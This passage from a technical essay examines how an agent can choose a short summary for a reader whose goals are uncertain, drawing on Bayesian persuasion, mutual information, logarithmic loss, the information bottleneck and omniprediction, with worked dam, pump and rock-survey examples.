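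With three messages, the reader can use at most three valves. If the agent names the floor, the reader always gains 4. If the reader relied on three of the wing valves instead, they would gain 5 in nine of the twelve rooms, for an average of 3.75. Any mixture of floor and wing valves averages less than that, so naming the floor is best. With four messages, the agent can name the wing, and the reader always gains 5, the most anyone could gain.

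The floor gives no information about the wing, so the two summaries have zero mutual information. If an agent wrote the best report with three possible messages and then learned that it could use a fourth, it would have to start again. Shortening the best long summary doesn't always give the best short one, even when the reader's values are fully known.

An extra message can also be worth more than the one before it. Suppose the building instead has two floors and three wings, with six equally likely rooms. Closing the right floor valve is worth 8, closing the right wing valve is worth 21, and closing a wrong valve is worth −1,000. The reader can also do nothing, which is worth 0.

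| Number of messages | Best summary | Value to the reader | Gain from the last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | 0 | – |
| 2 | The floor | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | The wing | 21 | 13 |

With two messages, the agent could instead say whether the leak is in one particular wing. The reader would close that wing's valve in a third of cases and otherwise do nothing, for an average of 7, so naming the floor is slightly better. The second message therefore adds only 8, but the third adds 13. An agent that stops lengthening its report when the next message seems to add little could stop too early.

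Giving the agent one more possible message always helps the reader, unless the reader is already doing as well as they would with the full facts. *Natural Abstraction* tests this claim with a safe that explodes if anyone enters the wrong five-bit password. Two possible messages are enough to help. The agent can say either "the password is 00000" or "it is something else", so the reader opens the safe in one case out of 32 and leaves it alone otherwise. This requires the agent to be free to group the passwords in any way. If it could report only the first few digits, the first four would be worthless to a reader who would not risk a 50% chance of an explosion.

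The best summaries at different budgets are somewhat related. If the best partition is unique at each of two budgets, and both partitions divide the same set of states into the same number of pieces, they divide it the same way. Otherwise the agent could replace the division in one partition with the division from the other without making the reader worse off, so that partition would not be the unique best.

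### When the summary is a recommendation

If the reader's utility function is known and there are at least as many messages as actions, the agent can leave out the facts and recommend an action. It can replace each possible long report with the action the reader would choose after reading it. A reader who receives only "approve" then knows that the long report was one of those that would lead them to approve. Approval is the best action after each of those reports, so it is also the best action on average over them. The reader therefore follows the recommendation and acts as they would have done with the long report.

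In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove a general version for a sender who chooses what a receiver will learn. The sender can replace any signal with a "straightforward" one, whose messages are recommended actions that the receiver always follows. The receiver takes each action with the same probability in each state as before, so the new signal is worth as much to both of them as the old one.

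Whether a recommendation helps the reader depends on whose utility function the writer used. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a judge who gains 1 for a just verdict and believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and can choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best investigation leads to a recommendation to convict every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. A defendant the prosecutor recommends convicting is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge is just willing to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants and reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases. Acquitting everyone without an investigation would also be right 70% of the time, so the recommendations don't help the judge. Recommendations based on the judge's utility function would use the same two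 messages, convict and acquit, and would always be right.

A recommendation can also replace a report only for certain readers. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) gives the exact condition for a reader whose choice depends only on their beliefs after the message. If the reader would choose an action at each of two beliefs, they must also choose it at every belief in between. Readers who maximize expected utility satisfy this condition. An official violates it if they sign a geological report only when they are at least 90% sure that the rock is sound or at least 90% sure that it is unsound. If the agent replaced both kinds of clear finding with the message "sign", the official could think the rock equally likely to be sound or unsound, and would refuse to sign.

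An agent that does not know which reader it has can still make recommendations, but each message must then cover every possible reader. Murra-Anton and colleagues use *action plans*, which specify an action for each type of reader. For the dam, such a message might be "approve if you are A, reject if you are B or C". The four states call for four different plans:

| State | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
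|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget, habitat spared | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Within budget, habitat lost | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Over budget, habitat spared | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Over budget, habitat lost | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Sending the right plan therefore takes two bits, as many as reporting the full facts, whereas one bit is enough for a known reader.

### How much a reader can lose

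The theorem rules out a short summary that is best for everyone, but a reader who receives the wrong one may lose little. For example, the reader described earlier gains 1 for naming the right group. If there are 1,024 equally likely states in two large groups and the agent puts one state in the wrong group, its summary is no longer the best, but this reader loses only 1/1,024. The loss can also be severe, as when B receives Cost and gains nothing from it. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which has to be worked out for the readers and decisions at hand.

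The proof also does not show that all summaries are equally good. Both-good helps A, B and C, and Match helps none of them. An agent that expected one of these three readers would have a clear reason to prefer Both-good, even though Reader D would object. Every partition has its own ideal reader only because the theorem covers every possible utility function, including those that no likely overseer has.

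*Natural Abstraction* similarly argues that requiring all utility functions to agree is a worst-case test, which ignores how many readers gain from a summary and by how much. The test also treats the states as interchangeable, because relabelling them leaves the set of possible utility functions unchanged. The states are no longer interchangeable if the readers' actions lead to outcomes in a shared environment and their utilities depend only on those outcomes. A single partition can then sometimes be the best of its size for all the readers.

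## Can a general measure of information choose the summary?

An agent that doesn't know what its reader wants could try to tell them as much as possible, which in Shannon's terms means sending the summary that carries the most bits about the state. This rule depends only on the states' probabilities and the budget, not on the reader.

The number of bits a summary carries is its mutual information with the state. This equals the entropy of the state, which is 2 bits for the dam, minus the entropy $H(S \mid M)$ that remains, on average, after the reader sees the message $M$:

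$$I(S;M) = H(S) - H(S \mid M).$$

Cost leaves two equally likely states after either message, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and Cost carries 1 bit. The same is true of Habitat and Match. With Both-good, "yes" identifies the state, but "no" leaves three equally likely states, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so Both-good carries only 0.81 bits.

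If the agent ranks the four summaries by bits, Match ties for first and Both-good comes last. But Match is worthless to Readers A, B and C, and Both-good is the only one of the four worth anything to C.

More summaries tie as the number of facts grows. With ten independent yes-or-no facts at even odds, every summary that splits the 1,024 states into equal halves carries 1 bit. About one in forty of all possible one-bit summaries does this, so a huge number tie for most informative.

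When the odds are uneven, the rule favours facts that are hard to predict over facts that matter to the decision. Suppose the dam has a 1% chance of collapsing, and a reader gains 1 by approving a dam that stands and loses 1,000 by approving one that collapses. Learning whether the dam will collapse provides about 0.08 bits and raises this reader's expected utility from 0 to 0.99. Learning whether the project's file number is odd provides a full bit but doesn't raise the reader's expected utility.

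### More bits and worse decisions

Counting bits respects the Blackwell order, because a garbling never carries more bits than the summary it came from (the data processing inequality). But one summary can carry more bits than another without being at least as good for every reader.

Suppose the rock under the dam is either sound or unsound, and two surveys can test it. Sure-or-Blank gives the correct answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise comes back blank. Nine-in-Ten always gives a verdict, which is correct with probability 0.9. If the rock is equally likely to be sound or unsound, Sure-or-Blank provides 0.7 bits of information and Nine-in-Ten about 0.53. Sure-or-Blank provides at least as many bits at any other odds, because its bits minus Nine-in-Ten's are a concave function of the prior probability that the rock is sound, and the difference is zero when that probability is 0 or 1.

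A reader who must classify the rock and gains 1 for being right still does better with Nine-in-Ten. At even odds, this reader gets 0.9 from it and only 0.85 from Sure-or-Blank, because they have to guess after a blank. The cautious reader from the drilling example, who builds only if the probability of sound rock is above 0.95, prefers Sure-or-Blank because Nine-in-Ten never makes them confident enough to build.

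Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, credit Körner and Marton with discovering this kind of mismatch in 1975, and add an example in which the better signal also makes fewer distinctions. In a version of their example about a pump, a mechanic can carry one spare part, a seal or a casing, and gains 1 if the pump needs that part and nothing otherwise. The mechanic can see one of two warning lights before setting out.

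| Condition of the pump | Probability | Chance that the Coarse light is on | Chance that the Fine light is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good order | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Worn seal | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Cracked casing | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The Coarse light depends only on whether the casing is cracked. The Fine light is as good a guide to the casing, since it too comes on in a third of the cases where the casing is intact. It also gives some information about the seal. In total, it carries about 0.66 bits about the pump's condition, against 0.31 for the Coarse light.

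With no light, the mechanic should bring a seal, which is the right part 3/8 of the time. With the Coarse light, the mechanic brings a casing if the light is on and a seal if it is off, and is right half the time. If the Fine light is off, the pump is probably in good order, and a seal is right a quarter of the time. If it is on, a seal and a casing are equally likely to be right. On average the mechanic is right 3/8 of the time, the same as with no light, so the Fine light doesn't help. It is good at showing when the pump is in good order, but neither part is useful then.

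Rauh and colleagues show that an engineer could make the Coarse light from the Fine one by scrambling the Fine light's input. Whenever the casing is intact, the engineer feeds the Fine light either "good order" or "worn seal", chosen at random. Scrambling a signal's input can thus help a reader, which scrambling its output can never do.

Rauh and colleagues also state that the finer signal carries at least as much information for every distribution of the states, but their proof recalculates the coarse signal for each distribution. If the two lights instead stay as they are in the table, and a worn seal and a cracked casing are equally likely, the Coarse light carries 0.46 bits and the Fine light 0.19. The pump example therefore holds for the stated probabilities but not for every distribution, whereas Sure-or-Blank carries more bits than Nine-in-Ten at any odds short of certainty.

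### Logarithmic loss

Mutual information is also the value of a summary to one particular reader. This reader is a forecaster, whose action is to state a probability for every state. If the forecaster gives the actual state a probability of $q(s)$, they pay

$$\ell_{\log}(s,q) = \log_2 \frac{1}{q(s)}.$$

*Logarithmic loss* scores a forecaster on the probability they gave to the actual state. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting their honest probabilities, and that expected loss is then the entropy. A summary therefore reduces the expected loss by its mutual information with the state, so an agent that maximises this information is writing for this forecaster. Whether the rule is neutral depends on whether the forecaster fairly represents other readers.

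In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014), Jiao, Courtade and colleagues start with any loss function and measure the benefit of a message by how much it reduces the lowest expected loss a reader can achieve. They impose one requirement, the Data Processing Axiom, under which relabelling or merging states must not increase the benefit if it preserves all the information the states carry about the message. They prove that if there are at least three states, the benefit must equal mutual information, up to a constant factor.

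The axiom excludes most readers with particular concerns, although it seems modest. The proof first uses it to show that the states are interchangeable, because relabelling them preserves all the information. If we relabel the dam's states so that the budget and the habitat swap places, Cost becomes Habitat, so the axiom requires the two summaries to be equally valuable. Reader A cares about money and not about wildlife, so Cost is worth 0.5 to Reader A and Habitat is worth nothing, which violates the axiom.

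Jiao and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that without it, the benefit of a message would have no unique measure. That is true, but the value of a message differs between readers, and the axiom removes this difference by assumption. The theorem also fails when there are only two states, because every symmetric convex function of the probabilities then gives a measure that satisfies the axiom.

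A second argument concerns regret. If the right probabilities are $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected extra loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Other decision problems lead to other formulas for the loss from acting on the wrong probabilities. If the reader's best attainable payoff varies smoothly with the probabilities, the formula is a Bregman divergence. In *Information Measures* (2014), Jiao, Courtade and colleagues prove that for three or more outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only Bregman divergence, up to scale, that stays the same whenever the data are transformed without losing any evidence about which of two distributions produced them.

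Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, explains why this uniqueness does not carry over to decisions in general. He finds the same kind of regret in data compression, forecasting, thermodynamics and investment, but the further condition that singles out the Kullback–Leibler divergence often fails. For some readers, the regret isn't even a Bregman divergence. In his example with two actions, the best attainable payoff has a kink at the probability where the reader switches actions. Every reader who approves a dam at some probabilities and rejects it at others has such a kink, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them.

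### What a bound can guarantee

The strongest practical case for logarithmic loss, which doesn't require it to be unique, is that a forecaster who makes regret small under it also makes regret small under many other losses. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) proves this for forecasts of a yes-or-no event, scored by any loss function that is smooth, convex and *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by stating their honest probability. Given two technical conditions on forecasts near 0 and 1, the regret under such a loss is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the regret under logarithmic loss. The constant depends on the loss function but not on the forecast. The paper proves similar bounds for events with more than two outcomes, under further conditions.

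Painsky and Wornell tested the idea on 33,134 rain forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Some forecasts gave a zero chance of rain when it did rain, so the average logarithmic loss was infinite. They adjusted the forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier data by minimising logarithmic loss. The average logarithmic loss fell to 0.234, while the average squared error went from 0.0676 to 0.0675. A score that counted only right and wrong calls, with 35% as the threshold for calling rain, went from 0.0898 to 0.0901. Optimising for one kind of user therefore did almost no harm to the others. But the adjusted forecasts were still full probabilities and did not have to be compressed into a few messages.

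When the summary's size is tightly limited, the summary that minimises logarithmic loss can differ from the one that minimises another loss, even when the bound applies to both. Suppose a test of the rock has three equally likely results, which put the probability that the rock is unsound at 0%, 20% and 45%. The agent can send only one of two possible messages, so it must merge two of the results.

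| Results merged | Extra logarithmic loss (bits) | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 0.072 | 0.0067 |
| 20% and 45% | 0.035 | 0.0104 |

Merging 0% and 45% is worse on both measures. An agent that minimises logarithmic loss merges 20% and 45%, because this loss heavily penalises a reader for losing a certainty. A forecaster who is scored by squared error would rather merge 0% and 20%, and loses over 50% more if 20% and 45% are merged instead. The bound still guarantees that the extra squared error is at most the extra logarithmic loss in natural units, which is 0.024 here. But bounding the loss from each summary doesn't show which summary has the smaller loss.

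The theorem does not cover readers who choose among a few distinct options. A reader who builds whenever the probability of sound rock is above 0.5 does equally well with a stated probability of 0.6 or 0.9, so their loss is not strictly proper. Painsky and Wornell cite a result by Zhang that covers such losses, but it bounds only the square of the reader's extra loss, so reducing the logarithmic regret by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the extra loss by a factor of only 10.

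### The information bottleneck

Since the trouble with Match is that its one bit is about the wrong thing, the agent might count only the bits about what matters. Tishby and colleagues, who had objected to arbitrary distortion functions in rate-distortion theory, proposed this approach and called it the *information bottleneck*. The designer chooses a *relevance variable* $Y$, which is the fact or set of facts that the message should be about. If $X$ is everything the agent knows and $M$ is the message, the agent looks for the rule $\sigma$ that solves

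$$\max_{\sigma}\; I(M;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(M;X) \le R.$$

The message must reveal as much as possible about $Y$ while carrying at most $R$ bits about $X$. The designer does not have to write down what each error costs, because the costs follow from the probabilities. As Painsky and Wornell show, the information about $Y$ that the message loses is

$$I(X;Y)-I(M;Y)=E\big[D\big(p(y\mid X)\,\|\,p(y\mid M)\big)\big].$$

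This is the average regret of a forecaster of $Y$, scored by the logarithmic rule, who has the message instead of everything the agent knows. Harremoës and Tishby (2007), in *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure*, accordingly describe the method as rate-distortion theory with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distortion. They also show that the method has some properties that no other divergence would give it.

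The method no longer needs a distortion function, but somebody still has to choose $Y$. For the dam, with a limit of 1 bit, the best summary is Cost if $Y$ is whether the dam is within budget, and Habitat if $Y$ is whether it spares the habitat. If $Y$ is whether both facts are good, the best summary is Both-good, and if $Y$ is whether they agree, it is Match. If the designer avoids choosing by letting $Y$ be the whole state, every summary that carries 1 bit is equally good, because the method again compares summaries only by how many bits they carry.

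Choosing $Y$ takes less knowledge than writing down a utility function, because the designer needs to know which question matters to the reader but not which answer the reader hopes for. The same $Y$ serves both Reader A and an opponent who would approve the dam only if it were over budget, even though they want opposite decisions.

Knowing what a reader wants to know is sometimes not enough to choose the summary. Both readers in the drilling example care only about whether the rock is sound, yet they need different one-bit summaries. Reporting whether at least eight tests passed gives 0.48 bits about the rock, the most that any two-message summary can. The bottleneck therefore selects that summary even for the cautious reader, who gains nothing from it. The cautious reader needs to know whether all ten tests passed, which gives only 0.18 bits. A short message has to be accurate around the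 threshold at which the reader changes their decision, and the relevance variable doesn't include that threshold.

Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, address this by putting the decision into the formula. They still measure compression by $I(M;X)$, but they replace $I(M;Y)$ with the amount by which the message reduces the expected loss of a specified decision-maker. Let $r_m$ be the forecast of $Y$ that a reader should make after message $m$, and let $\ell(y,r_m)$ be its loss if the truth is $y$. The rule for sending messages then takes the form

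$$\sigma(m\mid x)\;\propto\; q(m)\,\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,r_m)\Big),$$

where $q(m)$ is the overall frequency of the message and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on usefulness and less on compression. Their algorithm updates the forecasts, the frequencies and the rule in turn until the result stops improving, although it may stop at a solution that is only locally best. With logarithmic loss, it reduces to the original bottleneck.

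Kamatsuka and Yoshida ran the algorithm on a small example, in which $X$ and $Y$ each have three values and there are two messages. They plotted usefulness against compression for both logarithmic loss and squared error. The heights of the two curves aren't comparable, because one is in units of information and the other in units of variance, so it is more revealing to compare the message rules. At almost the same compression, about 0.36 bits, one rule sends the first message with probability 0.20, 0.96 or 0.78, depending on the value of $X$, and the other with probability 0.34, 0.99 or 0.94.

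From the printed probabilities, one can calculate that the first rule does better on squared error and the second on mutual information. (The paper labels them the other way round, apparently by mistake.) The best summary therefore depends on the loss function even when $Y$ and the amount of compression stay the same, but in this example each rule falls only about 4% short of the other on the measure where it does worse.

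### The reader behind the measure

Kamatsuka and Yoshida draw on an earlier theorem of theirs that makes it unlikely that any other measure of information in a large class is neutral. Each measure in the class is some measure of uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that remains after the message. The uncertainty must be a concave function of the probabilities, which ensures that a message never increases it on average. Every such measure equals the value of the message in some decision problem.

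If the designer measures uncertainty by entropy, the corresponding reader is the logarithmic forecaster. If the measure is variance, the reader estimates a number and is penalized by the squared error. If it is the chance that the reader's best guess at the state is wrong, the reader gains 1 for naming the state correctly. For the dam, this last reader is right a quarter of the time with no information and half the time with any of the seven one-bit partitions. All seven therefore tie, including Both-good, which came last among the four summaries when the agent counted bits.

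Mutual information can also describe a summary's value to a gambler. Harremoës traces this connection to Kelly, who showed in 1956 that logarithms appear when a gambler cares about the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Suppose a gambler bets on a long series of dams like this one, dividing all their wealth among the four possible states each time, and a bookmaker returns four times the stake on the actual state. With no information, the gambler bets equally on all four states and their wealth never changes. With Cost, the gambler splits the money between the two remaining states, and their wealth doubles every time. Match also leaves two states, so it is just as profitable. Both-good multiplies the gambler's wealth by 4 a quarter of the time and by 4/3 otherwise, for a long-run average factor of about 1.75. For this gambler, each extra bit doubles the growth factor, whatever the bit is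 about.

Bits measure value so well here because the bookmaker offers the same return on every state and the gambler can divide the stake as finely as they like. Harremoës notes that the link with information theory is weaker even for ordinary investments. An overseer who must approve or reject a dam is in a very different position, because the same decision is right in several states and some mistakes are much worse than others.

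Logarithmic loss is a more reasonable default when the summary is allowed many bits. If the summary removes nearly all the uncertainty about the relevant facts, Painsky and Wornell's bounds imply that any reader with a smooth loss will have little regret. But if the agent has only one bit to describe four states, at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the agent has to choose which reader's question to leave unanswered.

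## Can one summary serve many possible readers well enough?

Since no short summary is best for every reader, an agent with several possible readers has to compromise. It can assign each reader a probability and choose the summary with the highest average value. Or it can ignore probabilities and choose the summary that minimizes the largest regret of any reader on its list. The regrets for the dam are as follows.

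| Summary | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Habitat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both-good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The three partitions that single out one of the other states also have a worst regret of 0.25, but C's regret is 0.25 under them and zero under Both-good. No one-bit summary, even a random one, brings the worst regret below 0.25, because its values to A and B never add up to more than 0.5.

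### Weights and scales

If A's stakes triple, A gains 3 by approving a dam within budget and loses 3 by approving one over budget. A's regret under Both-good then rises to 0.75. The worst regret under Cost is still 0.5, which is now the smallest of any partition.

A random summary does better still. The agent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer according to Cost or Both-good, then sends "yes" or "no" without revealing which it used. A and B then each have a regret of 0.375, the lowest worst-case regret possible. A writer guarding against the worst case therefore sometimes needs randomness, which is never necessary when writing for one known reader.

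Tripling all of A's utilities doesn't change any of A's choices, so nobody could tell from A's behaviour whether the stakes are 1 or 3. But the choice between Cost and Both-good depends on which it is. To compare regrets, somebody has to decide how much a gain to A counts against a gain to B.

With the original stakes, Both-good is worth 0.25 to each of the three readers, so its average value is 0.25 whatever their probabilities. Cost is worth 0.5 to A and nothing to B or C, so its average value is half of A's probability. Cost is best when A's probability exceeds one half, Habitat is best when B's does, and Both-good is best otherwise. If A's stakes are tripled, Cost beats Both-good when A's probability exceeds one quarter.

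A prior over readers combines their utility functions into one, using each reader's probability as a weight. A summary's average value is then its value to a single composite reader, whose action is a plan for what A, B and C would each do, and whose utility is the weighted sum of theirs. The worst-case method also weights the readers, but implicitly. For example, with A's stakes tripled, the coin-toss summary is also one of the best on average if A has probability 1/4 and B has 3/4.

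The agent could avoid a common scale by measuring how much of the full facts' value each reader gets from a summary, as a share. Both-good gives A and B half of that value and C all of it, and these shares stay the same if A's stakes triple. But this method gives a reader with trivial stakes as much protection as one with vital stakes. Its result also depends heavily on which readers are on the list. A reader who wanted the dam only if it was within budget and destroyed the habitat would get nothing from Both-good. Every summary that merges two states would give some possible reader nothing.

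Regret also depends on which readers are on the list. Suppose the list includes every reader who gains 1 by approving the dam in some set of states, of which there are 16, and loses 1 by approving it in the others. The four partitions that single out one state now tie with a worst regret of 0.25, and the three that pair the states have 0.5. The agent learns that it should single out a state, but not which one. The both-good state stood out earlier because A, B and C all want the dam when both facts are good.

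### Summaries written before the question is known

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) extends the worst-regret method to cases where an agent has to prepare for a very long or infinite list. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

In this theory, a *task* is a finite set of actions with a loss between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. These limits provide the common scale. The agent has evidence $Y$ and writes a summary $U$, and only then does someone announce a task $t$ from a known family $\mathcal T$. Let $b_Y(t)$ be the lowest expected loss a reader can achieve with all the evidence, and $b_U(t)$ the lowest with the summary. The *future-task information* is the least information that keeps regret at or below $D$ for every task:

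$$R_{\mathcal T}(D)=\inf_U\big\{\,I(Y;U)\;:\; b_U(t)-b_Y(t)\le D\ \text{ for every } t \text{ in } \mathcal T\,\big\}.$$

This is the rate-distortion problem with a family of readers instead of one. If the family contains every finite decision problem and the allowed distortion $D$ is zero, the summary must be a sufficient statistic. De Heide (2026) proves this in *Statistical reduction before the target is known* for finite sets of states and observations.

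De Heide also shows that an investigation can require more observations when the question is unknown. Suppose a reader will ask about one of $m$ independent facts, and each observation bears on only one of them. An agent that must finish observing before it hears the question needs, on average, exactly $m$ times as many observations as it would if it knew which fact the reader would ask about. De Heide stresses that this factor arises because the facts are completely separate, and that observations bearing on several facts would change the problem.

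To find out what the summary must keep, Soltanalian defines the *decision-regret state*. This is a table that shows, for each task and action, how much worse the action is than the best one given all the evidence:

$$X(t,a)=E[\ell_t(a,S)\mid Y]-\min_{a'}E[\ell_t(a',S)\mid Y].$$

Here $\ell_t(a,S)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the state is $S$. Under some technical conditions, the agent can replace any summary of the evidence with a summary of this table, without using more information or changing the regret for any task. If the only possible readers of the dam report are A and C, the two over-budget states have the same table, because in either state both readers should reject and would lose 1 by approving. Three messages are enough to serve A and C perfectly. If B is also a possible reader, all four tables are different, so the agent needs four messages.

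A summary that ignores this table can waste space. In Soltanalian's one-bit example, the evidence consists of two independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the only task is to predict the first. A summary that gives the second fact exactly and gets the first wrong with probability $q$ carries $2-h(q)$ bits, where $h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. A summary of the first fact alone, with the same error rate, carries $1-h(q)$ bits. The extra bit in the longer summary describes the second fact, so it doesn't help predict the first.

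Condensing data too early can be inefficient if more tasks are added later. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) shows that compressing a feature extracted from the data can be as efficient as compressing the data itself for the original task, but require more bits once a second task is added.

### How the questions overlap

The number of possible questions is a poor guide to how much the agent must keep. Soltanalian compares two families that each contain $N=2^k-1$ yes-or-no questions. In the coordinate family, each question is about a separate independent fact. In the parity family there are only $k$ facts, and each question asks whether an odd number of some selection of them are true. In both families, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and no two answers are correlated. If a wrong answer costs 1, the families need

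$$R_{\text{coord}}(D)=N\,[1-h(D)],\qquad R_{\text{parity}}(D)=k-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log_2 N,$$

where $\varepsilon=2D(1-2^{-k})$. With $k=10$ there are 1,023 questions. Answering any of them without error takes 1,023 bits for the coordinate family and 10 for the parity family. If the reader tolerates an error rate of 10%, the figures fall to about 543 and 7.3.

The best rule for the parity questions is to report the true state with probability $1-2D$ and a random state otherwise, without indicating which. A random state gives the wrong answer half the time, so every question has an error rate of $D$.

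The dam's two facts give three parity questions. Reader A asks whether the dam is within budget, and B asks whether it spares the habitat. D, who collects cases for a study, asks whether exactly one of the two facts is good. The formula gives about 0.45 bits for a summary that leaves each reader with a regret of 0.25. The both-good summary, which reports only whether both facts are good, leaves all three with the same regret but carries 0.81 bits. However, the 0.45 figure is an average over a long run of dams, all judged by the same reader. For a single dam, the random rule needs four possible messages.

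Accepting a small error rate can also make a summary much shorter. In another of Soltanalian's examples, the state consists of one main fact and a case number, which could be any of 1,024. Each case number has a task that asks for the main fact, with the answer reversed if the state has that number. Answering all 1,024 tasks perfectly takes 11 bits. An agent that reports only the main fact uses one bit and gets each task wrong once in 1,024 times.

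In *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound for families of yes-or-no questions. A summary of order $d^*\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits can answer any question in a family with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. Here $d^*$ is the family's *dual VC dimension*, the largest number of its questions that can receive every combination of answers. For $k=10$, $d^*$ is 1,023 for the coordinate family and 10 for the parity family.

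The proof also gives a way to write the summary. The agent starts with an empty list of questions. Whenever the answers to the listed questions don't predict the answer to some other question accurately enough, it adds that question. When no such question remains, it reports the pattern of answers to the listed questions. Each addition raises the entropy of the pattern by more than a fixed amount, but the number of possible patterns grows too slowly for this to continue for long, so the list must be short.

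Suppose a reader wants to know whether the dam will cost more than some amount, and the agent doesn't know which amount. There are infinitely many such questions, but $d^*$ is 1, because a dam that costs more than 10 million also costs more than 5 million. The agent can divide the possible costs into ten equally likely brackets and report which one contains the actual cost. The reader then has to guess only if the cost falls in the same bracket as their amount, which has a 10% chance. A sensible guess is wrong at most half the time, so the error rate is at most 5%.

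### When no finite summary is enough

For some sets of possible readers, no finite summary serves every reader well. If there are infinitely many independent facts and the reader may ask about any of them, any finite summary will leave some questions that the reader can answer little better than by tossing a coin.

The loss is greater if the reader may have any number of options. Suppose the agent has exactly measured a length that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 metre, and the reader must say which of $n$ equal intervals contains it. With $K$ possible messages, the reader is right with probability at most $K/n$. For any fixed $K$, the regret approaches 1, the largest possible, as $n$ grows. Soltanalian proves a general version for all tasks with finitely many actions. The lowest worst-case regret that finite summaries can approach equals the total probability in the *singular*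 part of the joint distribution of state and evidence. Roughly, this is the part concentrated on combinations that would have probability zero if the state and evidence were independent. This probability is 1 for an exact measurement of a continuous quantity, and 0 if the states can be listed one by one and the evidence reveals which is true.

Whether one summary can serve many readers well can depend on whether there is a limit on how many actions they have. In one example there are infinitely many independent facts, and the evidence reveals the $j$-th with probability $1/j$. If the agent knows its reader will have at most $d$ actions, for any fixed $d$, a finite summary can make the worst regret as small as desired. If the same summary has to serve readers with any finite number of actions, the worst regret is 1 whatever the agent keeps.

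These results concern only the information the agent retains. Soltanalian treats computing a summary separately. The results also require the agent to already know the family of tasks.

### One forecast for many losses

Machine learning has a similar problem when people use the same forecast for different decisions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a person has an infectious disease. A false negative is much more serious if the person is about to work in a nursing home than if they are going for a walk. A designer who trains a predictor for one of these decisions may have to train a new one for the other.

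An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor $f$ that serves a whole class $\mathcal L$ of loss functions. It assigns each case $x$ a probability that the outcome $y$ will be 1. The comparison is with a class $\mathcal C$ of rules that go directly from a case to an action. For every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal L$, there must be a function $k_\ell$ that turns the forecast into an action so that

$$E[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))]\;\le\;\min_{c\in\mathcal C}E[\ell(y,c(x))]+\delta.$$

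The rule $c$ can differ for each loss, but $f$ stays the same. The true probability of the outcome satisfies this condition with $\delta=0$ for every loss, because each action's expected loss depends on the case only through that probability. The reader treats the forecast as correct and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

A learner usually can't find the true probabilities from limited data. Gopalan and colleagues therefore sort the cases into groups and forecast the average outcome in each group. They require the forecast to be *multicalibrated*, meaning that, on average over the groups, the rules in $\mathcal C$ are almost uncorrelated with the outcome inside a group. If the loss is convex and doesn't change too abruptly, a reader who acts on this forecast does almost as well as any rule $c$ in $\mathcal C$. Because the loss is convex, the expected loss doesn't rise if we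 replace $c$'s actions within a group by two averages, one for the cases where the outcome is 1 and another for those where it is 0. The two averages are almost equal because $c$ is almost uncorrelated with the outcome, so $c$ does hardly better than the best single action for the whole group, which the reader already takes.

Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration alone isn't always enough if the losses are not convex. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reports a later theorem that also covers non-convex losses and replaces multicalibration with a weaker pair of conditions.

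In some settings, no forecaster can serve every possible loss well. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study a forecaster who makes $T$ predictions in sequence, learning each outcome before the next prediction. They consider bounded *proper* losses, for which an honest probability is always an optimal forecast. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of outcomes and such a loss for which the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the better of two simple rules by at least $T/12$ on average. The proof uses losses that jump at a precise probability, like those of a reader who switches from rejecting to approving at that threshold. The threshold can be chosen after the outcomes are known, so that one of the two rules was always on the right side of it.

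The excess loss grows much more slowly if the range of readers is limited. Earlier work kept it to about $\sqrt T$ for a finite list of bounded losses fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues achieve about $T^{1/3}$ for all proper losses that satisfy a curvature condition called mixability, including logarithmic loss and squared error. They also prove that no forecaster can improve on this rate for the whole class, except by logarithmic factors.

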